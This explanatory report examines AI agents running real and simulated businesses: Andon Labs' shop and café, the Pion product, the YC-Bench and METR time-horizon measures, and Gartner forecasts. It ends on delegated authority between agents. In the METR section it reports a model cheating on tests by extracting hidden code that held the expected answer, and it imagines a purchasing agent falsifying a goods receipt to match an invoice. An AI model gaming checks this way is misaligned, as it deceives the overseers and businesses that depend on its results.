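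After five months, the shop had $61,186 of the $100,000 left, according to the newsletter LobsterBlog, which cites a report in *TIME*. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue at about $20,000 and the bill for Luna's language model at about the same amount.

These figures probably understate the loss. The shop took in $20,000 and its balance fell by $39,000, so it spent about $59,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI bill to $20,000, which would leave only about $1,500 for stock, wages, the mural and everything else. Andon Labs presumably paid some of these costs from another account.

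Luna's pricing was part of the problem. It charged $48 for a history book that normally costs $25. But a new gift shop with this rent might have lost money under any manager. Andon Labs says it never expected the shop to make a profit, and there is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

### How Luna came to dismiss an employee

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs published a post titled *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*. In a passage that The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes, the company called Luna's decision the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. The accounts of the case give this order of events:

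| Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Luna | Wrote an attendance policy: three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days bring a written warning, and repeated violations after that can lead to dismissal |
| Luna | Lost track of the policy for months |
| The employee | Arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts |
| Andon Labs' staff | Asked Luna to search its memory for existing policies and to assess whether the employee was still a good fit |
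| Luna | Suggested a formal warning |
| Andon Labs' staff | Gave Luna further guidance |
| Luna | Recommended dismissal |
| Andon Labs' staff | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Goryachev describes the terms of the policy, and MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports the suggestion of a warning.

The reports that follow the company's post agree that the dismissed employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Some reports give the number of late arrivals as 27, but that appears to cover the whole staff, because LobsterBlog writes that Luna told "every late employee" not to worry on all 27 occasions.

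Accounts differ on whether the employee had received any warnings. The Next Web writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, while Goryachev writes that Luna let every late arrival pass. The policy calls for a written warning before dismissal, so if Luna had never issued one, its first suggestion followed the policy and its second skipped a step.

It's also unclear how much of the final recommendation was Luna's own. MENA Startup Digest mentions only "further guidance", but LobsterBlog, again citing *TIME*, reports that a manager at Andon Labs had made clear that dismissal was the goal. If so, Luna supplied the wording for a decision a person had already made. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson defended the result, saying that the store's policy was clearly stated and that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

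Even on the account most favourable to Luna, nothing would have happened if Andon Labs hadn't asked its question. Finding the policy doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. In a July incident that News Anyway places after the dismissal, an employee warned of a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue".

A timekeeping program could have prevented most of this by counting each employee's late arrivals and notifying Luna after the third in 30 days, much as a timer can alert a purchasing agent to a late delivery. Luna would then not have to remember the earlier late arrivals and could judge whether the employee had a good excuse.

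The story changed as it spread. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, presents the dismissal together with the shop's "significant financial losses", and its title suggests that the dismissal led to the losses. None of the detailed accounts supports this. High rent, few sales and an expensive language model are enough to explain the losses.

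### The café that stopped buying pastries

An agent called Mona manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where the baristas are human. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona's first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

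*Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) was an enthusiastic early report, published in May after about two weeks of trading. By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, the language model cost at least as much as the café took in. Curious visitors probably account for some of the early success.

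Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) also attributes the poor sales to a lack of food. The café was throwing away unsold pastries during the summer, so Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food. In November, the only food on the counter was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left.

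The records show unsold pastries as a cost but don't show customers who walk out, so the decision could look like a success to an agent that sees only orders and sales. The barista knew otherwise, but Mona needed some way to find out. The telephone on the wall was meant for comments to the manager, but Kenh14 reports that it only repeated the opening hours. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if it cut the stock of brackets to save storage costs and never learned which customers had gone elsewhere because their pumps were late.

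### Pion

Andon Labs began offering its system to other companies on 14 September 2026, under the name Pion. According to the Russian-language report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), the user sets a general direction for the business, and an agent called Andonos assigns tasks to other agents, checks their progress and sends the user updates. The agents can use a secure terminal, email, a telephone, a browser and bank accounts. The user can step in at any level but doesn't have to deal with the other agents directly.

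Andonos is more central than Seymour Cash was, because much of what the user knows about the business passes through it. If it overlooked the missing pastries, the user's updates would probably leave them out.

The businesses on Pion, including the shop and the café, were still losing money when Pion launched. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report, attributes the early losses of the shop and café to rent and wages, and adds that by late 2025 the best models could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office at a profit. The machine had advantages that a normal business lacks, because Andon Labs' staff kept it stocked and it stood in an office full of customers, presumably rent-free.

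Pion opened as a preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs offered grants to some teams willing to test it. A result from a company that pays for the system and has no stake in its success would be stronger evidence than another experiment by its makers.

### Which parts ran without people

Petersson describes the businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). The record is more mixed:

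| Part of the business | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing stock and prices | Decided both | Pointed out some of the mistakes |
| Buying | Luna and Mona placed orders themselves | Approved Claudius's purchases |
| Handling goods | Nothing | Delivered, shelved, prepared and served |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and made offers | Andon Labs became the legal employer |
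| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |
| Employment law | Overlooked some requirements | Employees noticed, or Andon Labs stepped in |
| Supervision | Software compared Luna's behaviour with its instructions | Andon Labs received alerts and could step in |

Routine buying came closest to running by itself. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human had approved beforehand. The post also mentions a broken checkout tool, which Luna referred to its "Board", the people at Andon Labs. An agent's description of its own independence isn't strong evidence, but the order for 1,000 toilet seat covers also suggests that nobody was approving purchases.

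The agents also handled some exceptions, often badly, and Andon Labs has never stopped supervising them. The company formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so that no one's income depends on an agent's judgement alone. Staff opinions of the arrangement vary. etailment describes Luna's messages as friendly and its approach to time off as generous, while Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

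Anthropic gave its agents a narrower task and involved people less. In April 2026, it let Claude agents buy and sell second-hand goods for 69 of its employees, and they negotiated 186 deals without human intervention. The goods were worth about $4,000, or roughly $21 a deal, so mistakes cost little. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Their results differed markedly, but *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that the participants couldn't tell. A company that lets an agent negotiate with suppliers could pay too much for months without noticing.

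### Why simulated companies are easier to run

Before it rented any shops, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending business for a year. Every model failed at first. The best one sent the FBI a report of a financial cybercrime in progress and declared its business metaphysically impossible. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human baseline, but in the phase that followed, the agents in Anthropic's office still agreed to illegal onion contracts. The simulation evidently left out many situations that real customers create.

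*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a startup. An agent begins with $200,000, eight employees and a list of possible contracts from six clients. It chooses the contracts, assigns the employees and pays salaries every month. About a third of the clients are adversarial. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts a job, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent isn't told which clients do this and has to work it out from its own failures.

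The agent also has to write down what it learns, because it sees only the last 20 turns of its history and a set of notes it can edit. If it doesn't record that a client is unreliable, it will eventually lose the evidence.

He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Five models finished with an average of more than $200,000, but only three (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) consistently finished above that amount. Those three each averaged more than $1 million. Of the 36 runs, 14 ended in bankruptcy.

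The paper attributes 47% of the bankruptcies to a failure to detect adversarial clients. That figure is hard to reconcile with the total of 14 bankruptcies, because 47% of 14 is 6.6, which isn't a whole number. It may be a share of missed deadlines, which the researchers also sorted by cause. The agents' choices are better evidence that these clients matter. Half the models accepted adversarial jobs more often than they would have by picking at random, while the three best models largely avoided them.

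Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that The Next Web names as the basis for Luna, went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run, it wrote itself a rule on turn 7 to take one job at a time, then accepted four on turn 8. Luna had similar trouble with the attendance policy, but here the agent could still see the rule when it broke it. The instructions were partly to blame, because they told every agent to run several jobs at once when possible, which was often bad advice in this simulation.

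When the researchers let four models see more than the original 20 turns of their history, three did best with 30 turns and got worse beyond that, while the fourth did best with 20. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded mainly by maintaining its notes, which it rewrote about 34 times per run, but it once accepted a job from a client on its own blacklist.

The simulation also makes agents look far cheaper than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $86 per run and ended with an average of $1.27 million in simulated money, so its cost hardly mattered. In the Stockholm café, model costs could consume a whole day's revenue. The simulated startup has plenty of well-paid contracts, while a real café has to find customers and earns only a small amount from each order.

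### Agents in ordinary companies

Purchasing is an obvious place for large companies to start using agents, and some vendors say their agents already do it. Freehand (2026), which sells teams of agents for purchasing and payments, announced in February that its product was live at several of the 500 largest US companies. Its agents read emails and invoices, compare them with contracts and company policies, and act directly in the customer's ERP system. The pump manufacturer would need something close to this to buy its brackets.

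Freehand reports that early customers cut the time to process and reconcile invoices by 80% to 90%, and the manual effort in procurement by 30% to 50%. By these figures, people still do at least half of the manual procurement work they did before. In its announcement, Freehand doesn't name the customers or say which tasks people still do. It also gives no error rate, so the time savings don't show whether invoices were paid correctly.

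Surveys cover many more companies in much less detail. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on profit was 37%, no higher than the year before. Companies may need time to turn a new tool into savings, or they may be using agents mostly for work that has little effect on profit.

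Few companies hand their most important work to agents. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey, only 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes. This is compatible with the McKinsey result, because a company can roll out agents widely and still have an employee approve everything they do.

*Measuring Agents in Production*, a December 2025 study, asked people who build and run such systems about their agents and found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. A step is probably closer to a single action, such as looking up a supplier, than to a whole stage of a purchase. The reference solutions in the payments benchmark average about 112 tool calls, so an agent that stopped for a person every ten calls would need help about eleven times per task. The study predates the current models, and developers may since have let their agents run longer.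 They may also have chosen short runs so that a person can catch errors early.

### What these surveys can't show

McKinsey's count of companies that are scaling agents doesn't show how many let them work without people. The pump manufacturer could truthfully say it is scaling agents if it used them in five factories to summarise suppliers' quotations while a buyer approved every order. A competitor whose agents order, match and pay without human review would give the same answer. Similarly, the number of A2A's supporters is weak evidence of how many orders pass through it.

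The person who fills in the form may not know either. An executive may report the plan the board approved without knowing how often the clerks in accounts payable correct the agent. Questions about trust measure attitudes, which may not match the agent's performance. Some managers distrust an agent that works well, and others trust one that keeps paying duplicate invoices.

Undetected mistakes, such as the agent's approval of the $45,000 invoice in the TRACE example, don't appear in surveys. A company also has trouble judging how the software affects its profit, because sales, prices and staffing change at the same time.

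Companies already hold better evidence in their systems of record. The paint company's purchasing log shows whether a person or software performed each recorded step. A company that uses agents could count the purchases that went from request to payment without a human entry, then check how many had to be reversed or corrected within six months. It would need both numbers because an agent could raise the first by missing exceptions. Neither number would include the help that employees gave the agent by phone or email, so someone would still have to ask the clerks about it.

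## When do forecasters expect agents to run whole processes alone?

If companies published how many purchases run from request to payment without a person, forecasters could extend that trend. Since companies don't, forecasters often extend another one, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI models complete ever longer tasks.
2. A business process is made up of such tasks.
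3. Standards such as MCP and A2A remove the friction between one task and the next.
4. Agents will therefore soon complete whole processes.

There is good evidence that agents can complete longer tasks, at least in software. It is much less clear that the tasks in a purchase are similar to software tasks.

### How researchers measure the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

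METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks newer models, explains the calculation. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of the task's length, so the chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

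A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

METR's time-horizon chart reached the end of its scale in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update has longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks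 that would take a person about a working week and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

On the original trend, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from a working week to a working month takes about two doublings, which would take seven or eight months at the new pace.

The individual figures are less certain than the trend. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Human times for the longest tasks are often estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times.

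Some models also cheat on the tests. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how the researchers scored its attempts to do so. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A purchasing agent could similarly change the goods receipt to 1,000 brackets so that it matches the invoice.

### From half the time to 99 times in 100

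An accounts payable department can't use an agent that pays the right amount only half the time. METR points out in its note on limits that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes matter and are hard to spot.

The logistic curve gives a rough idea of how far away that is. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

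(16 / 3.1)^β = 4, which gives β ≈ 0.845

A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and the matching task length is

t = 16 hours / 99^(1/β) ≈ 16 hours / 230 ≈ 4 minutes

The same calculation gives the lengths at other success rates, and how long each would take to grow to 16 hours if horizons doubled every four months:

| Success rate | Length of task on the curve | Time to reach 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
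| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 9 months |
| 90% | 71 minutes | 15 months |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 20 months |
| 98% | 10 minutes | 27 months |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 31 months |

Thirty-one months from May 2026 is December 2028. This date illustrates how much time requiring reliability adds and is not a forecast.

The starting figures are uncertain. The 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound, because METR's tasks couldn't measure longer horizons with confidence. A higher value would lower the 99% horizon. If the 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon were still 3.1 hours, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would fall below two minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would raise the 99% horizon to almost ten minutes and shorten the wait to 26 or 27 months.

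The 99% figure is also an extrapolation beyond what METR has measured. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would never appear to reach 99%.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, as the note on limits explains. Better results on very long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

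Figures from real work suggest that β may change over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished research tasks at the company on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve fitted to each month's two figures (a rough calculation, which OpenAI did not publish) puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

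Two rounded percentages a month are weak evidence, and OpenAI's researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. But if agents' ability to do long tasks is growing faster than their reliability on short ones, 31 months is too optimistic.

It could also be too pessimistic for routine purchases. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours in METR's tests. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could tell which tasks were in the reliable third wouldn't have to wait for agents to reach 99% success across all tasks.

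### Why a purchase is a different kind of task

A bracket purchase is short by METR's measure, which counts the time people spend working on a task. Most of the sixteen days between order and delivery is waiting, and the buyer, the manager and the clerks might spend two hours on it in total. In 2025, the best models passed a 50% time horizon of two hours, meaning they could complete tasks of that length at least half the time, so length can't be the main reason people are still involved in the process.

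METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and software can grade the results. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelance contractors, who have no background in the project. A buyer who has dealt with the same supplier for ten years knows much more than a new hire, including things nobody wrote down. The tests METR described in January also had no tasks in which an agent exchanges several messages with a person. Purchases involve many such exchanges, such as when the supplier asks about the coating.

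Task length may not predict success in every kind of work, either. METR notes that OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance software jobs and how often models completed them, even though a job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes.

Models also do worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer right away. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where software can verify success and is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm.

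The steps of the bracket purchase differ in this way. Software can check immediately whether the order, the goods receipt and the invoice agree. The company may take a year to learn that it chose an unreliable supplier, and it never learns how the other suppliers would have done. Agents should therefore become good at matching invoices well before they become good at choosing suppliers.

Some newer tests come closer to office work. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own work tasks. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities,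 met the standard it sets for employees.

Naam argues against extrapolation using figures from inside AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

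Part of this gap comes from how the two sides count hours. An expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need, so a ten-hour task in METR's tests might be a one-hour task at OpenAI. Dividing by ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. These are research tasks, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a purchasing department.

The connecting standards, MCP and A2A, don't define what a quantity of 10 means or supply data that a company never recorded. Gartner (2025) surveyed managers of marketing technology, and half thought their organisations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need. Standards might reduce this problem in time, but someone still has to clean up data such as the supplier list.

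### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has published the most widely applicable forecasts with dates. In June 2025, it predicted rapid growth in agents and the failure of many projects (Gartner, 2025). Two months later, it made a more ambitious forecast for business software (Gartner, 2025).

| Forecast | Wording | What someone would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications "integrated with task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026" | Applications with a real agent, out of a fixed list |
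| Gartner, August 2025 | By 2027, "one-third of agentic AI implementations will combine agents with different skills" | Running systems, and the agents in each |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027" | All projects started, including those that companies merged or renamed |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI by 2028" | Applications, by the same or a different test |
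| Gartner, June 2025 | By 2028, "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions will be made autonomously" | Decisions, which nobody lists |

The forecast for the end of December 2026 is now due, but it is hard to score because Gartner's release doesn't list the applications or set a minimum amount of use. The release also gives the forecast as 40% in its opening but as "up to 40%" later, which would be true even if the share were 12%.

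The 40% figure also depends on what counts as an agent. Gartner separates agents from assistants, which don't operate independently of human input, and complains that vendors confuse the two. The figure is plausible if an application counts whenever its vendor offers something called an agent, because SAP, Microsoft and AWS all support agents and many companies use their products. But if the agent has to complete complex tasks from start to finish, as Gartner's definition suggests, there is little evidence that the share is near 40%.

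Surveys don't settle the question because they count companies. McKinsey's 40%, for example, is the share of large companies that are scaling agents, even if only a few of their applications have one. In Gartner's October 2025 survey of marketing managers, 81% said their organisations were piloting or already using agents, but 45% of those with agents in pilots or production said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance.

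Gartner's June and August forecasts are hard to reconcile. In June, it expected agentic AI in 33% of enterprise software by 2028, and in August it expected task-specific agents in 40% by the end of 2026. Either its analysts became much more optimistic over the summer, or they define "agentic AI" more narrowly than "task-specific agents", but the releases don't make clear which.

The forecast about decisions comes closest to covering whole processes, but it is also the vaguest. The bracket purchase might involve one decision, the choice of supplier, or thirty, if every price check counts. A firm could pass 15% by letting agents approve thousands of small invoices while people made all the important decisions.

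The growth forecasts could still hold even if companies cancel many projects. If they start ten and cancel four, the other six may still run a large part of the business. Gartner expects cancellations because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. It also estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents actually did, so some of the cancelled projects may never have involved agents, strictly defined.

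All of these forecasts could come true with people still involved in every process. In the last of the five stages in Gartner's August release, dated 2029, at least half of knowledge workers learn to work with, govern or create agents.

Gartner has a commercial interest in both kinds of forecast. It told software executives that they had three to six months to set their strategy for agents, and it sells research and advice on how to do so. A warning about failed projects gives executives another reason to buy that research and advice.

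### Forecasts of automated organisations

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-level scale of AI progress. The first four levels are chatbots, systems that reason, agents that act, and systems that help to invent things. The fifth is AI that can do the work of an organisation. The scale gives the order in which OpenAI expects these systems to arrive, but no dates. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this prediction, since it sells the models that would reach these levels.

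The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the top level in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms. He argued that people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI might be and too little to what a firm could do with software workers. The firm could copy its best buyer a thousand times, with everything that buyer knew, and the copies could share what they learned. The essay is mainly about what such firms would be like, so it offers little guidance on when they might appear.

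Andon Labs also expects autonomous organisations and sells Pion for running them, although its own shop and café were losing money at the launch.

The shortest timelines come from people who expect AI to speed up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic this autumn and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded that an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, now seemed likely in 2027.

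In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if it hadn't come close by the end of 2028, assuming no effort to slow it down. He also sees a substantial chance that 2027 brings either full automation of AI research or a more capable AI that can do all digital tasks.

An AI that could do all digital tasks could do everything in the bracket purchase except handle the goods. Such an AI would address the doubts about judgement much better than another few doublings on software tests would. But companies would still have to let it do the work. The pump manufacturer would have to give it access to the ERP, agree terms with suppliers and accept the risk.

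Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for the faster pace. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also depends on the companies for access. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

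Forecasters who accept the trend can still get very different dates from it. The AI Futures Project's model includes a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. In January, METR noted that changing this one parameter could move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Little data was available to choose between the values.

### What could still keep people in the process

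Exceptions are the most obvious obstacle, and the time people spend on them doesn't fall in proportion as agents improve. METR warns that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. Suppose a buyer spends ten minutes on each of 100 problem orders a month. If a better agent leaves only 50, but each takes 20 minutes to fix, the buyer saves no time.

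Supporters can reply that the company doesn't need to automate every exception. It could let the agent settle small ones, such as a missing box of screws, and accept an occasional loss. That would leave people in the process, but far fewer of them.

Much of what clerks know isn't in any system. The paint company's log shows when users cancelled and re-entered invoices but not why. Patel's idea of copying a good worker is one possible answer, because an agent that had learned the reasons could pass them to every copy without writing a manual. But the agent has to learn them first, and Luna's lost attendance policy suggests that agents also have trouble keeping what they learn. A company could record more of its calls and emails for the agent to read, if its employees and suppliers agreed.

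Old software can also cause delays, because connecting agents to it can disrupt work and require costly changes, according to Gartner. An agent could avoid those changes by using the old program's screens, as an RPA bot does. But in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models misread what was on the screen. If that gap still held, a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would mean one of 10 to 24 minutes on visual tasks. The gap has probably narrowed since, but a company should test an agent on its own stock program before relying on either figure.

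Liability may keep a person in the process even after the agent does the job better. A manager who could lose her job over a wrong payment may want a person to approve it. The usual reply is that companies already accept small errors from automated systems when the savings are larger, and can limit how much an agent may spend.

The cost of running the agents also matters. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September and about the value of the whole bracket order. A purchasing clerk's work needs far less computing than AI research, and prices are falling. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. But the café in Stockholm shows that even a cheap model can be expensive for a business with small sales.

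### Changing the process to suit the agents

All of these objections assume that the company keeps its process and replaces its clerks with agents. Gartner suggests that in many cases companies should rethink the work from scratch.

The pump manufacturer could remove some of the cases in which somebody has to use judgement. It could require a coating code on every order, so that no agent has to ask for one. It could buy brackets only from suppliers that confirm orders in an agreed format, and pay after delivery so that no agent has to chase a refund. The warehouse could weigh each pallet automatically to catch short deliveries. For orders below €500, the manufacturer could stop requesting three quotations and let the agent buy from a list of approved suppliers.

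This is probably the best reply to the objections, but it makes automating whole processes depend less on better models. Once every order has a code, a fixed price and a standard format, a workflow engine can handle most of the purchase without a language model. Gartner recommends agents where a decision is needed and ordinary automation for routine work. The redesigned purchase might run without people but with very little autonomy.

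The timetable would also depend on suppliers and contracts. The manufacturer can switch to a new model in an afternoon, but it can't make a supplier change its order system, and it may have to wait for a three-year contract to expire before it can ask for that change.

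## How is authority passed down a chain of agents?

A supplier that accepts orders from agents takes a new risk, because the agent placing an order may have no right to spend its company's money. Suppose the pump manufacturer's finance director lets a purchasing agent buy parts for up to €10,000 per order. The purchasing agent hands the search for brackets to a sourcing agent, which sends a €2,400 order to a supplier's agent. The supplier has never dealt with the director, and the sourcing agent is two hand-offs away from her.

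To judge the order, the supplier has to know who sent it (authentication) and what the sender may do (authorization). The sourcing agent could prove that it belongs to the pump manufacturer and still have no permission to buy anything. Delegation is a hand-off that also passes on authority to act for someone. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, defines it as the transfer of "a subset of privileges".

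According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action in question. In the bracket order, each hand-off raises these questions again:

| Hand-off | Who acts, and for whom | Limit | What the next party can check |
|---|---|---|---|
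| Director to purchasing agent | The purchasing agent, for the manufacturer | €10,000 per order | The director's login and her spending limit in the company's records |
| Purchasing agent to sourcing agent | The sourcing agent, for the manufacturer | €2,500, for brackets only | A credential that identifies the director and the sourcing agent |
| Sourcing agent to supplier's agent | The supplier's agent, for the supplier | No right to spend the manufacturer's money | A signed order, and proof that the sourcing agent may place it |

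The supplier's agent works for the supplier, so the manufacturer's authority normally stops at the company boundary. That authority would extend further if, for example, the supplier could book freight at the manufacturer's expense. The supplier's agent would then need a spending limit too.

### A credential that identifies the director and the agent

The quickest way to give an agent authority is to give it the director's password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that this has become common with both personal and company accounts. If the agent then ordered brackets, the manufacturer's records would show that the director had ordered them, and nobody could tell her orders from the agent's.

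OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, offers a better way. It lets one program use another within limits, as when an app reads someone's calendar without knowing the password. An authorization server issues a token, a piece of data that the program presents with each request. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, extended the standard so that a program can exchange one token for another. The bracket order could use it like this:

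1. The sourcing agent sends the server two tokens. One represents the director, and the other proves the agent's own identity.
2. It names the system where it will use the new token, here the manufacturer's ordering system, and the permission it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens. The director's token can include a list of who may act for her, so the server can turn away any other agent.
4. The server issues a new token with the director as its subject and the sourcing agent as its actor.

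If the server leaves out the actor, the result is impersonation, and the ordering system can't tell the agent apart from the director. The standard allows both forms and lets each company's server decide which to issue.

The new token can also list the purchasing agent as an earlier actor, but Jones and colleagues prohibit the receiving system from using earlier actors to decide on access. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that somebody has tampered with the purchasing agent. The token shows that an order came through that agent, but under the standard the manufacturer's ordering system can't refuse the order for that reason. Instead, the manufacturer has to stop the server from issuing such tokens.

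The history is also hard to use across several companies. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors over successive exchanges. Their draft proposes six ways to record it. Some disclose only part of the chain or only the current actor, which would suit a supplier that doesn't want to reveal its subcontractors. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) similarly finds that different types of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone. Both texts are working drafts, so a company can't assume that its suppliers' systems follow either one.

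### Why rights should narrow at every hand-off

The sourcing agent needs to order brackets. It doesn't need the director's full limit, and it certainly doesn't need her access to the payroll. If R₁ is the set of things the purchasing agent may do, R₂ the same for the sourcing agent and R₃ for any helper it calls on, the company wants

R₁ ⊇ R₂ ⊇ R₃

so that nobody further down the chain can do more than the agent before it. A misled helper can then do only a little damage.

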